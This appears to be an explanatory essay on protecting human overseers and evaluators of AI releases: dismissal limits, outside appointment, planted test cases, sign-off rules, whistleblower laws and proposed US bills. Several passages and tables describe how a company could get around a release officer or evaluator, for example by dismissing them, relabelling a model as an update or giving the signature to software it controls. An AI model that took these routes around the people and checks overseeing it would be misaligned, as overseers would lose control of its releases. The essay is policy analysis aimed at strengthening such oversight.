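Protecting a reviewer who catches nothing that the software misses wastes money. If the reviewer does catch something, the right protection depends on how the employer would get approval without that reviewer. For example, a rule against dismissal does not help a reviewer who keeps the job but stops receiving files, and a rule that every file needs a signature does not help if the employer can appoint someone else who will sign.

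| Protection | What it prevents | Easiest way round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dismissal | Replacement by a person | A pretext | Bad overseers stay |
| A single fixed term | Replacement by a person | The promise of a later job | Experienced people leave |
| Appointment and pay by an outsider | Replacement by a person | Making the outsider dependent on the company | Higher fees |
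| A legal duty to keep a human decision | Replacement by an automated check | A person who signs whatever the software proposes | Salaries, and worse decisions if the software is better |
| Outside control of the software's settings | Replacement by an automated check | Changing the data that the software receives | Slow adjustments |
| No effect without sign-off | Bypass | Redefining what needs a signature | Queues |
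| A duty to report narrowed roles and overruled refusals | Bypass | Vague reports | Paperwork and leaks |

### Keeping the same person in the post

Protection from removal narrows the gap between an overseer's chances of keeping the job after approving and after refusing. In the earlier example, overseers pandered once that gap passed 37 percentage points. A list of permitted reasons for dismissal gives little protection if the manager whose project the overseer refused also decides whether a reason applies. Meta's compliance officers are safer because only a committee of outside directors can remove them.

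The evidence that job security protects a reviewer's power to refuse is indirect. Pennsylvania's judges gave longer sentences as a vote on their jobs approached, which suggests that the risk of losing their jobs affected their decisions. A direct test would give secure jobs to a random subset of the people who review AI decisions and compare their decisions with those of the other reviewers.

Employers can also find another reason to dismiss someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Any list of permitted grounds for dismissal would have to include discrimination,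 because employers must be able to act on genuine cases. But a protection rule can at least require that someone outside the company hear the evidence.

Overseers who hold shares in the company can be threatened with losing them, as well as their jobs. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Shares also give an overseer a personal interest in a successful launch. A company can avoid this by paying its overseers entirely in cash, though it will probably need to offer more cash.

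A fixed term that nobody can renew gives the overseer no reappointment to worry about. But a long term makes things worse if the employer can end it early. Suppose an overseer has *n* years left and would lose all of them by being dismissed. In the notation used for Maskin and Tirole's model, the value at stake is

(*G* + *R*) × (*β* + *β*² + … + *β*ⁿ)

With *G* = 1, *R* = 2 and *β* = 0.9, keeping the job is worth 2.7 to an overseer with one year left and about 9.3 to one with four. The first overseer panders if refusing lowers their chance of keeping the job by more than 37 percentage points (1/2.7), but the second does so if it lowers that chance by more than 11 (1/9.3). A fixed term therefore needs protection against removal as well.

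It also reduces expertise. An overseer who needs a year to learn a system and serves for three is fully effective for only two. Towards the end, the overseer may start to consider working for the company they oversee. A two-year ban on taking such a job would reduce that temptation but also deter some good candidates.

The protection with the best evidence is taking the choice and payment of reviewers away from the party under review. The Gujarat reform did both, at nearly twice the usual fee, though it also added checks and bonuses. Changing only how the money is paid would achieve less, because a factory in Gujarat could have paid its auditor a flat fee in advance and still hired a more lenient one the following year. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations'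 results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

### How should an employer score overseers?

An employer must still be able to remove an overseer who does the job badly, so someone has to measure how well they do it. Agreement with the system is a poor measure. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong:

| Reviewer | Agreement with the system | Right decisions | Catch rate minus wrongful refusals |
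|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 90% | 86% | 0 |
| Catches 80% of errors but wrongly refuses 6% of correct outputs | 90.3% | 93.3% | 74 points |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 5% | 0 |

The careful reviewer agrees with the system about as often as the one who overrides at random. Even a manager who knew every right answer and ranked reviewers by how many decisions they got right would put the careful reviewer below the one who approves everything. The last column is *c* − *f* in the earlier notation, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides minus the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Reviewers can't raise it by always approving or always refusing.

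To measure *c* − *f*, the employer has to plant cases with known answers, both faulty and sound. If only faulty ones went in, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The employer also needs enough of them. For a reviewer who really catches 80% of errors, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of planted errors. With 25 of them it is 8 points, so a score anywhere between 64% and 96% would be unremarkable. With 100 it is 4 points. A reviewer who handles 5,000 files a year could receive 100 faulty and 100 sound test files without much extra work, but someone has to make them realistic and withdraw them before a planted benefit claim pays out real money.

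The reviewer's manager should not choose the test files, because a manager who wants to remove a strict reviewer could assign them the hardest ones. If an outsider chooses the files, the scores can support rules that protect reviewers from removal. The employer can still dismiss reviewers who miss errors or refuse too often, but can no longer use slowness as an excuse to dismiss a strict one.

Requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals also helps, but a reviewer who approves 95 of 100 files a day and spends two minutes explaining each approval will lose more than three hours. It would take less time to pick a random 5% of all decisions after the reviewer has made them and ask for reasons only then. Reviewers may use a language model to write plausible reasons, so a short conversation about a few files would be a better test.

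### Keeping a person in the decision

A law can bar employers from leaving a decision to software, as Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive does for closing a courier's account. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would extend this approach to AI development by letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

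A duty like this preserves the job but not the quality of the work, and it is expensive. A welfare office that makes 100,000 decisions a year needs about ten full-time staff if a person spends ten minutes on each. If software would have caught more errors than the reviewers, claimants also get worse decisions. The law could let an office drop the human step once software has caught more of the system's actual mistakes than the reviewers did in a fair test. An outsider would have to run that test, since an office could save ten salaries by making it easy for the software to pass.

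If the law allows an automated check, someone outside the company can control the check's settings. That would prevent unapproved changes like those Citigroup's traders made to their own limits, but the company could still influence the result through the information it gives the software, for example if a product team leaves a risk out of its questionnaire.

Outside control also slows reasonable changes. If Citigroup had needed an outsider's approval to loosen its price-movement limit in the volatile markets of March 2020, its system might have suspended many ordinary orders during a week's wait. A better arrangement would let the company tighten the check at any time and loosen it briefly in an emergency. The old setting would return automatically unless the outsider approved the change. Citigroup's looser limit would then have expired within days instead of lasting until the 2022 error.

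### Making a refusal stick

The simplest protection against bypass is a rule that nothing takes effect until the overseer signs, which was how Meta's risk reviews once worked. Companies dislike it because work piles up. If projects arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from submission to decision is roughly

1/(*m* − *a*)

where *m* is the number of projects the reviewers can finish in a week and *a* is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 12 a week and 9.5 arrive, a project takes about two working days. If the company cuts their capacity to ten, it takes ten working days. Cutting capacity by a sixth makes the process five times slower, so a company could starve its reviewers of staff and then point to the delays as a reason to abolish the rule.

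Government approval has the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to assess models before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If lawmakers tried to prevent long delays by treating 30 days of silence as approval, any model that an understaffed reviewer didn't reach in time would be approved without review.

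A company could also ignore the rule and accept the punishment. In the formula adapted from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, a company honours a veto only if it costs less than *V*/*r*, the long-term value of the overseer's trust. If overruling the overseer is illegal, let *F* be the fine and *p* now the chance of having to pay it. The condition becomes

*C* < *V*/*r* + *p* × *F*

In the earlier example, *V*/*r* had fallen to 5 million and the company overruled a veto that would have cost it 12 million. With a 50% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed 14 million to prevent this. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that three US states' laws on the most capable AI models cap a company's liability at $1 million to $3 million. A federal draft would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum for one violation would pass 14 million after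 two weeks. These laws do not specifically punish overruling an overseer, but penalties as small as the states' would rarely protect a veto that delayed a major product.

Employers can also bypass an overseer by slowly narrowing the job, so the overseer needs a way to make this known. US securities rules provide a model. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must report the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over its accounts. The former auditor then states in a letter whether the company's report is accurate.

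A similar rule for risk officers would have required a report from MF Global in November 2010, when Roseman lost his direct line to the board, two months before his dismissal. Lenders could then have asked why he had lost it, though the report would not have restored it. The company could have called the change a routine reorganisation, so the overseer needs the right to reply. Such reports take little work to write but can reveal trade secrets or security flaws, so some details would have to go only to a regulator.

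### What protection do AI whistleblowers have?

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and forbids dismissals, demotions and unfair appraisals. If someone is treated badly after reporting a breach, the employer must prove that it had other grounds.

The EU rules are most useful to staff at companies that build general-purpose models, because those companies' duties under the AI Act already apply. The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so a case worker who reports a ban on overriding the system before then is not reporting a breach of those duties.

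The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many AI risks are not yet illegal, so someone who warns about them may have no protection. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

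Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar by protecting staff who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that included nearly the same protections and extended them to contractors. Both were still proposals in August. The Great American AI Act, another federal draft, also includes whistleblower protections, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the act could override the three state laws.

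Under SB 53, as in the EU, refusing to approve something is not the same as reporting a danger. But SB 53 covers warnings to a manager as well as to the authorities, so a refusal might count as a protected report if the reviewer adds a paragraph describing a catastrophic risk. This would not help if the danger fell below the law's threshold, or if the reviewer told only an outside evaluator such as METR, because SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report.

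### Should governments put evaluators inside AI companies?

Whistleblowers have to take the first step, but evaluators who work inside the company can look for themselves. The SAFE AI Act would make some of these evaluators government staff. According to Hashim and colleagues, they would test models before the company's employees or the public could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also plan civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, and a company could release several generations of models in that time.

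Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would use independent verification organisations instead. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy group Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Competition could produce better tests, but if the companies choose their verifiers, it could also reward leniency, as it seems to have done in Gujarat. The White House has already given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors themselves.

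Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of frontier development. Amodei would also let the government block training or releases, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. That power is broader than the one in Anthropic's leaked bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after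 a safety backlash*.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates. Sacks argued that large AI companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. If an embedded team cost $20 million a year, for example, it would use 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that takes in $20 billion but 40% at one that takes in $50 million.

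Sacks's argument is a strong objection to a rule that covers every developer. A law that applied only to the largest developers would mostly avoid it, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier AI. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, and an exemption for small developers could leave these out. Even if Sacks is right, evaluators could still be useful at the companies that can afford them.

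### Who could dismiss the evaluators?

A law that required Anthropic to have evaluators might not stop it from replacing METR with a more agreeable organisation. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company could not dismiss the government staff, but their department could move them to other work, and the president could dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who decides on releases.

Legal protection against dismissal by a president can be weak. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. In September a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again.

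A president could use control over evaluators to favour one company or punish another. The free-market James Madison Institute predicts that a power to hold up releases will become "a tool of political power", and prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. But companies can withdraw from voluntary testing, so the advocacy group ARI (2026), which wrote to the Senate with other organisations in September, argued that audits must be mandatory as well as independent.

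Both kinds of pressure could be limited if all the large developers paid into a common fund and an agency assigned evaluators to companies at random. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* suggests a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits with stable funding. The institutes would be outside the president's administration, and a company could not drop one it disliked. But there are only about five leading developers and few experienced evaluators, so the same people would keep meeting each other, and some evaluators would probably hope to work for the companies later.

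### Designing a release officer's job

Suppose a law requires an AI company to have a release officer, who must approve each of its most capable models. A regulator appoints the officer for a single five-year term and pays the salary in cash from a levy on the industry. Only a three-person panel can dismiss the officer, and only by majority vote for misconduct, incapacity or repeated failure on test cases. The company, the regulator and a court each name one member of the panel.

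The law requires a human to approve each release. The officer may use software to search for faults, and the software may block a release but not approve one. The company's servers will not run a new model for customers or staff without the officer's digital signature, and the regulator defines what counts as a new model. A deputy with the same protections signs if the officer is ill.

The chief executive wants to launch a model on Monday, and the officer has refused. What the chief executive could do depends on which protections are missing:

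| Missing protection | How the launch could go ahead |
|---|---|
| Outside appointment and limits on dismissal | The company dismisses the officer and appoints someone who will sign |
| Legal duty to keep a human decision | The company gives the signature to software it controls |
| No launch without a signature | The company launches while the officer is still objecting |
| Outside definition of a new model | The company calls the model an update |

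Together these four protections close all three routes. The fixed term and cash salary reduce subtler pressures on the officer. If the company thinks the officer is wrong, it can appeal to the regulator, which must publish its reasons if it overrules a refusal. Without the right to appeal, one person's bad judgement could stop the company for five years.

Scoring the officer is difficult because the company releases only a few such models a year. The regulator could send the officer a mock release file every month and hide a fault in some of them. After five years, even 30 faulty files would leave a standard error of about 7 percentage points in the measured catch rate of an officer who catches 80% of faults. The panel could use these scores to identify a very poor officer, but not one who is slightly below standard.

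The post is also expensive. Say each model earns $2 million a day and the review delays it by three weeks, which costs $42 million. If the officer wrongly refuses one safe model in twenty and each mistake costs another 90 days, that adds an average of about $9 million per release, for a total of $51 million. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage and the officer would catch half of them. The post then pays for itself if at least about one model in 100 is dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is, the review costs ten times what it saves. The company bears most of the cost of the review, while other people would bear most of the damage, so it might not create the post voluntarily even if dangerous models were much more common than one in 100.

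Investors and employees could still pressure the regulator to overrule the officer, much as they forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back. A future government could appoint a weak officer or repeal the law. The officer also relies on the company's engineers for test results, and can refuse to sign if any are missing, but an engineer who has seen a model behave dangerously outside the tests may be afraid to mention it. The engineer needs protection too, but SB 53 would provide it only if the danger were catastrophic or the company had broken the law.
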